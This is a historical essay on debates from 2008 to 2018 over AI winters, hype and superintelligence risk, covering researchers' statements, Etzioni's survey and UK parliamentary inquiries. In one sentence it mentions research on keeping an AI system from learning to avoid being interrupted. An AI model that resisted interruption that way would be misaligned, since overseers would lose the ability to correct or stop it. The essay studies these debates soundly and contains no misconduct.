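An early warning came from James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute who had earlier managed research at DARPA. In *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, published in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, Hendler (2008) asked whether the field was heading for another winter and answered, "Not if we take action now." According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, he blamed the failure of expert systems on cuts to basic research in the 1970s and did not think it had been inevitable. Companies spent the 1980s developing ideas from earlier research, and by the end of the decade those ideas had run out, so nobody knew how to make the systems less brittle. In 2008 Hendler saw American and European funders moving money from basic research to applications again, and he expected a similar result in the 2010s.

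Hendler reverses the order of events in the disappointment argument, saying that funding falls first and products disappoint years later as a result. If he is right, more modest promises would not help much, but steady funding for basic research would. An official who accepted this would have a reason to look beyond near-term applications, whereas warnings of a winter are usually used to support focusing on them. The winter he feared did not arrive in the 2010s, when companies invested heavily in AI.

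The field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), addressed fears of intelligent machines in the same year. Its 1984 meeting, held under an earlier name, had discussed the "AI Winter". AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni. They were established researchers, and none came from the small groups outside the field that were warning about superintelligence at the time.

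The association asked the panel to consider when AI might succeed and how success would affect society, including the prospect of machines that matched or surpassed human intelligence. It also asked the members to respond to concerns that people might lose control of such machines, to distinguish realistic public fears from unfounded ones, and to consider whether guidelines or policies should constrain autonomous systems. After months of discussion by email and phone, nineteen of them met for two days in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had debated the risks of gene-splicing in 1975.

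The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that there was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel was equally sceptical of a "coming singularity", the radical transformation that some futurists expected from such machines, and of any large-scale loss of control. The chairs gave no vote, probability or date, and did not explain the technical reasons for the scepticism. But some members wanted research to define an intelligence explosion more precisely and to find out how likely its various forms were. The panel also generally agreed that methods for verifying the behaviour of complex systems deserved more work.

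The chairs wrote that laypeople, novelists and futurists tended to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook ordinary applications. They thought forecasts of both utopia and catastrophe were frightening because they suggested that people would lose control of what they had made. One of the panel's subgroups recommended telling people outside the field that the radical outcomes were unlikely, and turning their attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

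This is an early and clear case of leading researchers steering discussion toward the near term, but they did not justify it with either argument. The chairs' report does not mention an AI winter, a loss of funding or restrictive laws. It records growing public concern, which is the second step of the backlash argument, but does not predict hostility or cuts. The chairs said they wanted to reassure people because the feared outcomes were improbable. They also remarked that AI researchers openly found the field's progress somewhat disappointing, which they would not have advertised if they had mainly been trying to protect its reputation.

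The panel may also have changed its plan as it worked. AAAI lists a focus group on the "nature and timing" of potentially disruptive advances, but the corresponding group in the interim report dealt with privacy, collaboration between people and machines, and criminal uses of AI. The chairs did not explain the difference.

In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, and that warnings about risk, which came from outside AI, had seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. His recollection suggests that the panel's members had mostly believed what they said about timing, and that at least some of them were open to changing their view in response to evidence. If the earlier scepticism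 had come from concern for the field's image, faster progress would have been a poor reason to abandon it, since the image still needed protecting.

### Hype about deep learning and alarm about superintelligence

The progress that changed those minds came largely from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on data. Facebook hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, to direct a new AI laboratory. Soon afterwards, in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, Piatetsky (2014) asked him how far AI would go. LeCun compared research to driving in thick fog, where a new method that feels like an open highway may turn out to be a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He said every new wave of AI had brought "unbounded optimism, irrational hype, and a backlash", and that deep learning might do the same.

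LeCun used "backlash" to mean disappointment. His examples included rule-based systems, whose decline coincided with a real slump, and support vector machines, a method of classifying data that lost popularity without anyone calling the result an AI winter. So the pattern he described covers changes of fashion within the field, many of which do little harm, as well as collapses in its funding. LeCun added that none of the methods had been a complete failure, because each had left behind new tools and concepts.

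LeCun's better-known remark, which blamed past AI winters on claims people couldn't deliver on, comes from a later interview with *IEEE Spectrum*. Nicholas Carr reprinted the surrounding exchange in *Brains, real and metaphorical* on Rough Type. Asked for his least favourite description of deep learning, LeCun chose the statement that it works just like the brain. He thought the comparison gave the method an "aura of magic" and encouraged false claims. He was criticising exaggeration about existing systems, and his warning is more credible than a rival's would be because it concerned his own speciality.

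He did not mention superintelligence there. In 2014 he expected people to build machines that rivalled human intelligence eventually, but he doubted the singularity because growth that looks exponential may level off, and because futurists leave out whatever might slow it down. According to MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is often overhyped* (2018), Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon also aimed his criticism at existing products, complaining that opportunists were making overblown claims while billions of dollars went into AI companies.

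In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about superintelligent AI in his book *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk described AI as a possible threat to humanity. That November Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of the robot company iRobot, told readers to relax. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published on Robohub, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

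Brooks pointed out that a deep-learning program could label pictures of cats but had no concept of what a cat was, or that cats resemble dogs more than salamanders. iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner chose its own path around a room but had no concept of people or houses. Engineers had built winged aircraft for over a century before anyone made one land on a branch like a bird, an advance he attributed mainly to better mathematics, with some help from faster computers. He thought malevolent AI would require several much harder inventions, including goals of its own and a deep understanding of people.

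He also cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 forecasts of human-level AI. They found that experts predicted no differently from non-experts, and that both groups tended to expect human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. That is a fair reason to distrust a forecast of twenty years, but it applies equally to his own forecast of centuries. His technical points showed that the machines of 2014 were far from human-level, but not how quickly researchers would close the gap.

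Brooks called worry about evil machines "fear mongering" and "an immense waste of time". He did not say that the fear would reduce funding, provoke regulation or bring on a winter, so the essay is not an example of the backlash argument, though it would supply the argument's fifth premise, that the danger is too remote to justify the downsides. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) attributes overestimates of both AI's promise and its danger to one error, in which people see a machine do one thing well and credit it with the general ability that a person would need to do it. In a 2017 essay on the "seven deadly sins" of predicting AI, Brooks wrote that such mistakes made people fear things that were not going to happen. He later told the writer Martin Ford that no machine was anywhere near as good as an insect, so he was not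 afraid of superintelligence "anytime soon".

Two writers who took the risk seriously replied to this kind of reassurance in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014). They expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did, but wanted research to begin at once because they thought preparation would take several decades, as it does with climate change. They also argued that a machine might destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing something else, without having to "wake up" and turn against people. If they were right, Brooks's point that machines lack malice rules out only one version of the danger.

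Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel and now directed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, came closer to the backlash argument that month. According to the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Etzioni wrote that the popular fear confused intelligence with autonomy, since a calculator does not start calculating for its own purposes. He then warned that if "unjustified fears lead us to constrain AI", people could lose life-saving advances. He was concerned with restrictions on AI and did not mention research grants. Because he specified "unjustified" fears, his argument depends heavily on the fifth premise.

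### The dispute over what experts believed

In March 2016 Etzioni tried to settle the matter with a survey. AAAI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, six (7.5 per cent) expected it in 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5 per cent) in more than 25 years, and 20 (25 per cent) never.

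Etzioni, in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5 per cent of respondents placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He contrasted this with the surveys in Bostrom's book, which gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. He accepted that superintelligence was a valid long-term concern, along with jobs and autonomous weapons, but complained that gloomy predictions tended to leave out benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. The essay is sometimes relevant to debates about AI winters because it helped portray worry about superintelligence as a fringe view, but it contains no claim about a winter or lost funding.

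Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *MIT Technology Review* with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom too thought the surveys in his book gave too little weight to late dates, and had written that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough. Etzioni's results were also compatible with Bostrom's, since superintelligence should take longer than human-level AI, and more than half of Bostrom's respondents had put the date of a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. Dafoe and Russell said Etzioni could as easily have announced that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

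Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey. A fellow who feared superintelligence and expected it in 30 years would have given the same answer as one who did not fear it and expected it in 500. Etzioni's figures support only his narrower claim, that few of these researchers expected superintelligence soon. Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, which Dafoe and Russell cited, was not strong evidence on danger either, because only 29 of the 100 responded. More than half of those respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

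The more important disagreement was about how far ahead to look. Etzioni treated 25 years as the limit, and Dafoe and Russell answered that nobody would ignore climate change on those grounds. Etzioni said in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* that AI could certainly spell doom over a thousand years, but that discussing this should not distract people from jobs and weapons. The strength of that argument depends on whether work on the distant problem takes people or money away from the nearer ones.

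Dafoe and Russell also addressed the idea that a field protects itself by playing down its dangers. They wrote that Chernobyl showed that it could be unwise to claim a powerful technology carried no risk, and that it was "better to acknowledge the risks than to deny them". Russell developed the point in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that there would be no benefits unless people dealt with the risks, and that reactor accidents had severely curtailed the nuclear industry. On this view, an accident can reduce support for a field more than any warning can, and researchers who discourage discussion of a danger to avoid a backlash may make both the accident and the backlash more likely.

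Russell's argument works well where open discussion leads to precautions that prevent the accident. It is weaker where the danger is too distant or too poorly understood for any useful precaution to exist yet, as Brooks believed. It also does not show that warnings are harmless, since a field could lose support because of frightening talk and lose more because of an accident. But it does include the harm of false reassurance, which the backlash argument leaves out and which has to be weighed alongside the harm of alarm.

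In a short response on 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said all three agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and that a recent White House report had partly eased his concern about this. He did not answer the objection that the survey had never asked about danger.

That September, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Horvitz had launched as a successor to the AAAI panel, issued its first report, on AI and life in 2030. The group's 17 members found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They added that nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own or was likely to do so in the near future. They also warned that if society met AI mainly with fear and suspicion, it would make missteps that would slow AI's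 development or drive it underground, and would impede work on making it safe.

In this backlash argument the harm again comes from restriction, but the report adds a point missing from Etzioni's version, that restriction could make AI less safe. That gives even people who fear AI some reason to listen. The report did not independently confirm the earlier statements, however. Its chairman, Peter Stone, and four other members of the group that wrote it, including Etzioni, had served on the AAAI panel, and Brooks was also in the group. An official who read Brooks, Etzioni, the AAAI panel and AI100 would have found four statements of a similar view, partly from the same people.

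### Distraction, derailment and a new winter

*Communications of the ACM* printed several essays on the subject in early 2017. In February it published *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* by Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, who argued that danger comes from machines that are too dumb (Bundy, 2017). His examples of success were Deep Blue at chess, Boss at driving, Watson at quizzes and AlphaGo at the board game Go, each of which had great skill in one area and none elsewhere. People who assume that such a program is clever in other ways will trust it where it fails. For example, a medical system might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its knowledge.

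Bundy's best case was the Strategic Defense Initiative, which the Reagan administration proposed in 1983. Satellites would detect Soviet missiles and lasers would destroy them within seconds, too fast for any person to intervene. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that a false alarm could start the war the system was supposed to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for missiles, but human operators had stopped any retaliation. A group from Edinburgh met scientists from Britain's Ministry of Defence, who admitted that they agreed with this analysis.

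The example shows that exaggerated belief in machines can be dangerous even if researchers lose no funding. That danger is a better reason to correct hype than the risk of an AI winter, because it concerns the people whom the machines might harm. Bundy mentioned past cycles of hype only as evidence about technology. He wrote that he had lived through too many of them to expect the latest to deliver what the others had not. He did not predict funding cuts or public hostility.

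He complained that worrying about superintelligence obscured the threat from dumb machines, but some of the work he wanted would be useful against both. He asked for systems that recognise the limits of their competence, explain their reasoning and warn their users, and for verification methods that keep up as the systems improve themselves. The AAAI panel, which doubted the intelligence explosion, had also wanted better verification. When the same research serves both concerns, a committee does not have to choose between them, though it may still have to decide how much time and space to give each.

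Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, made the backlash argument much more directly in the same magazine. In *Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, he described a dominant public story in which machines surpass people, take their jobs, and possibly escape control and kill everyone. He wrote that this story risked "delaying or derailing practical applications" and pushing public policy in counterproductive directions. Kaplan grouped fear of unemployment with fear of extinction, although they could have quite different effects. Workers who fear for their jobs have a reason to oppose existing software, while people who fear superintelligence may object only to research on much more capable systems.

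Kaplan also said that few AI researchers shared the public's perception. On the other side, Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex, had listed prominent researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term singularity. Even if every name belonged there, the list shows only that some serious researchers were worried, not how common the worry was, so Kaplan's claim could still be true.

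The press was responsible for some of the alarm. In January 2015 well-known scientists and technologists, including AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for research on AI's effects on society. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), also writing in *Communications of the ACM*, complained that the media had "grossly distorted" the letter into doomsday scenarios. Journalists had exaggerated what researchers said, as they had in the *Life* article of 1970. Researchers could not prevent alarm merely by being careful themselves, and if they had said nothing, newspapers could still have quoted Musk and drawn on Hollywood.

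Luciano Floridi (2020), a philosopher at Oxford, wrote in *AI and Its New Winter* that a new winter was coming. He accused commentators of competing to make the most exaggerated claims, some presenting AI as a cure for everything and others as a superintelligence that would end up dominating people as if they were pets. He wanted them to apologise for misleading the public about a useful technology and for drawing attention away from real risks such as manipulation, loss of privacy and crime.

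Floridi used "winter" to mean something milder than a sharp fall in funding and interest, a stage in which business and the media calm down, investors become more discerning, and people come to terms with what AI can do. Much of that sounds healthy, but he warned of an excessive backlash in which people discard valuable tools along with the illusions. Like LeCun, he used "backlash" to mean disappointment, so his essay is a disappointment argument, and he treated talk of catastrophe as one more kind of hype.

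Floridi did not explain how that talk would lead to disappointment, since investors had not put money into AI expecting a catastrophe. He may have thought that both stories raised expectations by making AI seem more powerful than it was. That is plausible, but his three-page editorial contains no evidence for it. His forecast was also wrong if it meant a winter in the stronger sense, because investment in AI rose steeply in the following years.

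### Advocacy and interests

The plainest claim that alarm reduces support for research came from outside the field, from Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. In January 2016 ITIF gave its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for obstructing innovation, to "alarmists" who spoke of an AI apocalypse. Atkinson said that doomsday scenarios spooked policymakers and the public and would probably erode support for research. That June he published a report whose title begins "It's Going to Kill Us!" In it he listed human extinction as one of five myths about AI, with others about jobs and privacy, and urged policymakers to resist panic and speed up the technology's development.

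Atkinson advocated faster innovation, and he was predicting how legislators and voters would behave. Expertise in AI would not have made his prediction much more reliable. ARPA's AI budget grew during the automation scare of the early 1960s, which is some evidence against it.

Many of the researchers also had something to lose. Horvitz worked for Microsoft and LeCun for Facebook, and Brooks ran a company that sold robots. Scientific American wrote that Etzioni's institute was founded partly to counter the message that AI could threaten the human race. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, examined such motives in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He thought most scepticism up to then was honest intellectual debate, but he saw considerable potential for companies to exploit it to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had exploited doubts about the harm of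 smoking. He expected the tactic to work well because the subject is uncertain and sincere sceptics are easy to find. In a second paper that year, on misinformation about superintelligence, he argued that it is better to prevent false beliefs because they are hard to correct once they have spread.

Baum analyses what companies might do, and does not show that Etzioni or Brooks was insincere. Even proof of insincerity would not change the strength of their arguments. If Etzioni had had every motive to play down superintelligence, the same 54 fellows would still have answered "more than 25 years", and the survey would still have had no question about danger. Motive matters more when readers have to take a judgement on trust. The AAAI panel gave no technical reasons for its scepticism, so readers could rely only on its members' expertise and candour, and had good reason to ask what those members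 stood to gain.

The same caution applies to those who gave the warnings. One anonymous fellow in Etzioni's survey called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and said his institute existed to find threats to humanity, and LeCun told Piatetsky that futurists had an incentive to make bold predictions. It is also not obvious which message would have helped an AI researcher who wanted money. Extravagant promises had helped the field get funding in the 1960s, and fear of Japan had done so in the 1980s, so researchers who urged calm may have given up money in the short run.

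Researchers who worry about superintelligence can also fear an AI winter. In 2025 Russell, who had spent a decade warning about superintelligence, also warned that investment in AI could collapse. The two warnings are consistent because investors may lose their money if current methods earn less than expected, and a later method may still produce a machine that people cannot control.

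## Official documents in Britain, 2016 to 2021

Researchers who told the public not to fear superintelligence also advised legislators, sometimes on behalf of the same societies. In Britain, a committee of each House of Parliament held an inquiry into AI between 2016 and 2018, and both concentrated on systems already in use or nearly ready for use. Parliament publishes the evidence from witnesses as well as the committees' conclusions, so readers can see which claims the members accepted and which they left out.

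### The Commons hearing of May 2016

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry came first. Its *Oral evidence* (2016) is the transcript of the opening hearing on 24 May. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, began by contrasting Elon Musk's description of AI development as "summoning the demon" with the view that general AI was still decades away.

Nick Jennings, who sat on the Royal Society's working group on machine learning and had until recently been a government chief scientific adviser, replied that narrow AI was already routine in smartphones and on Facebook, but that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Later the MP Graham Stringer asked whether machines might get out of control, as in the film *The Terminator*. Jennings said this would not trouble anybody in the room in their lifetime, because the step from existing systems was very difficult and nobody knew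 how to take it. Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist at Imperial College London who spoke for the AAAI, agreed that such machines were a very long way off. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, added that too much science fiction would distract people from jobs and growth.

Not knowing how to build something is a good reason to doubt that it will arrive within a few years, but a weak reason to rule it out for the fifty or sixty years that the younger people in the room could expect to live. Jennings gave no probability, but on the next panel Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group that Nick Bostrom directed, did. He said that, across several surveys, the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He acknowledged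 that people who chose to work on AI might be optimists, but thought they knew the technology better than outsiders did.

Jennings could have been right about *The Terminator* even if the surveyed experts were right about human-level AI, because a machine could match people at nearly every task without escaping their control. But members who wanted to know whether general AI deserved their attention heard two very different answers in one sitting.

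Cotton-Barratt based only modest recommendations on his figures. He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that it was too early for definitive answers about the long term and that legislators should not try to supply them. But he wanted them, when making rules for the next few years, to consider whether those rules would still work if systems became far more capable. He also wanted more research on how to understand such systems and align them with human interests. He said such research would be premature for most technologies, which are easier to study once built, but that the effects of AI might be extreme enough to justify an exception. His evidence was roughly what Mitchell Waldrop had called for in 1984, when he urged AI researchers to meet public fears early with a considered position.

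Jennings also worried about public hostility and therefore recommended more discussion, though the same fear can be a reason to keep quiet about a distant technology. He praised the Warnock commission, whose work preceded the creation of Britain's regulator for human fertilisation, and contrasted it with genetically modified plants, where nobody had engaged the public early enough. He thought engagement should start at once, even though he believed general AI was a long way off.

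Nobody at the hearing mentioned an AI winter or suggested that talk of superintelligence might lead to researchers losing their grants. Several witnesses asked for more money. Philip Nelson, the chair of Research Councils UK, said that South Korea had been investing $100 million a year for about ten years. Edward Feigenbaum had made a similar appeal to foreign competition in the 1980s. Nelson proposed a national network of research centres that would cost hundreds of millions, which Buckingham called "peanuts" for a field that would eventually affect everything that moves. Stringer objected that there was little evidence that the existing robotics strategy had raised productivity. This exchange was the most relevant to the risk of another winter, if broken promises cause winters, because it concerned what taxpayers would get for their money.

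In Imperial College London's *Imperial's Vice-Provost lends AI expertise to the House of Commons*, Jennings said that some MPs and scientists had outlined "a scary future for AI". He said the evidence was meant partly to "inject a bit more realism" and to tell MPs about benefits to healthcare and other fields. At least one leading witness therefore set out to reduce alarm. He may simply have thought the alarm mistaken, and nothing he said suggests that he was protecting research budgets.

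### What the Commons committee kept

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016. The committee said it had taken up the subject because it had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and the government had been unable to produce one.

They mentioned the field's past disappointments in one sentence of the introduction, recalling "periods of optimism and progress, only to be followed by setbacks", before turning to the program AlphaGo's recent victory at the board game Go. They did not draw on those setbacks when they discussed general AI. They noted that nobody had yet developed it and that experts disagreed about when, or whether, anyone would. Then they quoted an article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists, who thought that dismissing highly intelligent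 machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". They did not include Jennings's assurance about the lifetimes of those present alongside this quotation.

The chapter on ethics and law draws on Jennings, Muggleton and Cotton-Barratt, among other witnesses. The members took from Jennings the importance of managing data properly and his advice to engage the public at once, including the contrast with modified plants. They quoted Muggleton on the need to test learning systems, find exactly where a failure occurred and retrain them. They also quoted written evidence from the AAAI and the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC), which called for people to prove and measure the reliability and safety of such systems before deploying them. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds had coordinated that submission after consulting a selection of the AAAI's more than 3,000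 members, so it probably reflected more than one expert's opinion. The AAAI's 2009 panel had also wanted better verification.

Cotton-Barratt's evidence changed most in the report, where a reader would take him for a specialist in the ethics of present-day software. The members quoted him on the opacity of AlphaGo, medical privacy, Britain's lead in studying the implications of AI, and who should help design its governance. They left his survey dates out of the introduction and the ethics chapter, along with his remarks on aligning machines with human interests and his request that new rules should still work for much more powerful systems.

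The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report still gave some attention to long-term safety. It described work by Google DeepMind and Oxford academics on interrupting an AI system without the system learning to avoid interruption, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The committee's main proposal on ethics was a standing commission on AI. The Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had asked for a commission on Warnock's model in joint written evidence, and two other organisations had made similar suggestions. The committee proposed something close to the institution that the groups most worried about superintelligence wanted, but did not adopt their reasons.

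The committee came closest to explaining its emphasis when it made a judgement about timing, remarking that some of the more transformational effects of AI "might still be decades away", while driverless cars and programs that help with cancer diagnosis had arrived. The members also thought it too soon for rules covering the whole sector, after Buckingham and the trade association techUK had warned that heavy regulation could stifle innovation. That warning shares the backlash argument's concern about restriction, but it does not involve public fear, because legislators can write bad rules even when they are calm.

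The committee was less cautious about economic promises. It repeated an estimate by Barclays Bank that investing £1.24 billion in automation could add £60.5 billion to the value produced by British manufacturing over a decade, or almost £49 for every pound. The bank based the estimate on a survey of manufacturers and its own economic model. The disappointment argument applies much more directly to this forecast than to Cotton-Barratt's comments about the 2040s, because a minister could spend the money and see within ten years whether it had produced the promised return.

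The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's press notice, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), was more reassuring. In it, the interim chair, Tania Mathias, said that AI had some way to go before it resembled *Star Wars*, and that present machines had narrow and specific roles.

### The Lords committee's opening question

The House of Lords appointed its own select committee on artificial intelligence (AI) in June 2017 to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. The members received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. Three professors came to the first session, on 10 October 2017: Bostrom; Wendy Hall of Southampton, who was about to publish a review of AI for the government; and Michael Wooldridge, the head of computer science at Oxford. The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, first asked them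 about the biggest opportunities and risks of AI "over the coming decade", according to the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*.

In 2016, none of the 80 AAAI fellows who answered Oren Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within ten years. Bostrom, who thought it the greatest danger of the century, could therefore answer the chairman's question fully without mentioning it, and he did. He spoke of insights into how the brain works, better search engines and advertising, self-driving cars, surveillance, facial recognition in China and autonomous weapons. Hall remarked that most of his examples were negative, and added benefits to health along with biased data and lost jobs. Wooldridge described AI as a new software technology that let computers do things they could not do before, such as translating speech. He said London was at the centre of a revolution he would not have predicted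 ten years earlier.

Bostrom was also cautious about existing systems. He said they had very little common sense or ability to reason, and that it was an open question how far researchers would solve this within the decade. He added that people often see a robot perform one task and wrongly assume it can do everything else a person with that skill could do. Rodney Brooks had blamed the same error for exaggerated fear of AI. Someone can evidently avoid this error about present machines and still worry about later ones.

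Viscount Ridley, a member of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, asked Wooldridge about a statement in his written evidence that there had been essentially no progress in general AI. Wooldridge replied that by general AI he meant the dream of conscious, self-aware machines that could hold a conversation like the one he was having with the committee. He called the goal nebulous and admitted that his verdict was possibly provocative. He said that general AI was "not in sight at the moment", but that this did not make it impossible.

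Lord Giddens doubted that a machine without experience of human society could grasp meaning. Bostrom answered that older programs had used a symbol for an apple without being able to recognise one, whereas a newer program could learn what apples look like from many pictures, and a robot could connect that knowledge to handling real ones. He saw this as progress on one of the obstacles to general AI, but did not claim that it amounted to general AI.

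The House of Lords committee defined artificial general intelligence as a machine that could think, or at least "simulate convincingly" all the intellectual capacities of a human being. A machine could meet that definition without being conscious. But the committee's only citation for its statement that general AI had seen little to no progress was a footnote to Wooldridge's submission, and Wooldridge had meant conscious machines. Researchers could have made no progress towards consciousness but a good deal towards machines that do most kinds of mental work. The committee had asked Wooldridge the right question, but it left his answer out of the paragraph in which it confined the report to narrow AI.

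### Edgerton's evidence on recycled claims

The final session, on 19 December 2017, dealt with public stories about AI. David Edgerton, a historian of technology at King's College London, thought it unhelpful to call any single technique world-transforming, and showed that the habit was old. In 1948 the American sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes had announced that atomic energy and supersonic transport would bring a fourth industrial revolution. In the 1960s Barnes instead dated the fourth revolution from 1935 and said that a fifth was under way.

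Edgerton then read out a passage from a 1963 speech by the politician Harold Wilson, without naming its author. Wilson had claimed that computers already had powers of memory and judgement far beyond those of any human being, that machine tools could reproduce themselves unaided, and that machines would assert control over people unless people asserted control over them. Edgerton told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that, unless there was evidence to the contrary, one should assume that most such rhetoric was "just reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago".

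Edgerton's argument counts against predictions of doom as well as promises of wealth, since Wilson's speech contained both. It is a sensible starting assumption, because many people have announced such revolutions and been wrong. But Edgerton allowed for evidence, and evidence about machines goes out of date. A claim about computers that was absurd in 1963 may be true of a later computer, and the only way to find out is to examine that computer.

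Edgerton did not say that exaggeration leads to funding cuts, and his examples fit poorly with that idea. Politicians and experts were still making much the same inflated claims decades later, which would be odd if such claims reliably ruined the people who made them. He also refused to put most of the blame on journalists. He saw a problem of "elite understanding", in which people decide that one technical advance drives social change and then treat specialists in it as authorities on society. The same objection applies to AI researchers who predict a public backlash, since their training gives them no particular insight into how voters behave.

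Ridley asked how one could tell in advance which technologies the public would turn against. He had known scientists, in biotechnology for example, who did not see a "freight train of controversy" coming. Edgerton replied that only a tiny minority of techniques become controversial, and that societies have to reject most inventions anyway because they produce far more than they can use. His first point suggests that a backlash is unlikely for a technique picked at random, but it is less reassuring for AI, which had already attracted far more attention than most techniques do. His second point weakens the assumption that public refusal is necessarily a loss.

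David Spiegelhalter, the president of the Royal Statistical Society, came closer to discussing the history of AI winters. He had worked on AI thirty years earlier, when people were making massive claims for expert systems, which he called "utter puff". He admired recent progress in translation and speech recognition but wanted to keep the name "artificial intelligence" for general systems that showed real intelligence. He wanted researchers to challenge exaggerated stories publicly and work with journalists on accurate ones, but did not suggest that they avoid the subject of general AI.

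### How the Lords used the history of AI

The report's opening chapter gives a more careful history than the one most warnings rely on. The House of Lords committee accepted Luke Muehlhauser's finding that later writers had exaggerated the optimism of the 1960s. It also wrote that it was "not in fact clear" whether the Lighthill report had led to cuts in research funding, as some people claimed, although scepticism had certainly grown. Given that doubt, the committee could hardly use the supposed cuts to prove that broken promises lead to lost funding.

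They blamed the second winter on the limitations of expert systems and on the internet, which drew attention to other ways of organising information. Their source for the uncertain figure of a one-third fall in DARPA's AI funding was *Thinking Machines*, a 2017 history of the field by Luke Dormehl, rather than a budget. On Britain's Alvey programme, the members reported its former director's view that it had put too much effort into pure research and too little into developing products. An official could take that as a historical reason, unrelated to hype, to favour near-term work.

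The members simplified this history when they drew lessons from it. They named three themes that they had "considered throughout this report". The first was that excitement about AI had repeatedly given way to disappointment because researchers could not keep their promises quickly enough. The other two were the growing power of large technology companies and the rise of China. The members' statement that they had considered past busts throughout is the best evidence in the report of the warning's influence.

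The members took the busts as a reason for caution about the current excitement. They based no decision about superintelligence on that warning, and they had set general AI aside fifteen paragraphs earlier on other grounds, so the report includes the warning but does not connect it to the near-term focus. The warning might still have made them readier to believe Wooldridge, but the published report cannot show whether it did.

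The members gave the history of AI as a reason for writing about "artificial intelligence" and not only "machine learning". Many computer scientists preferred the narrower term because they thought it more precise and less likely to mislead the public. Machine learning was the most successful branch of AI at the time, but that had not always been true and might not stay true. Past changes of fashion had also made the members less willing to rely entirely on the method that was then working, and they urged the government in their summary to look beyond deep learning and invest in less researched areas of AI to maintain innovation.

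That is close to what James Hendler wanted in 2008. It also shows that a committee can take the field's past busts seriously and still conclude that the state should support more speculative work. The history of AI winters does not by itself imply that official advice should discuss only what exists now.

The committee had also commissioned Angélica Agredo Montealegre, a doctoral student at King's College London, to research earlier government policy on AI. It wrote in general terms that this research had informed its recommendations, but did not connect it to its decision about narrow AI.

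### Fear, hype and public trust

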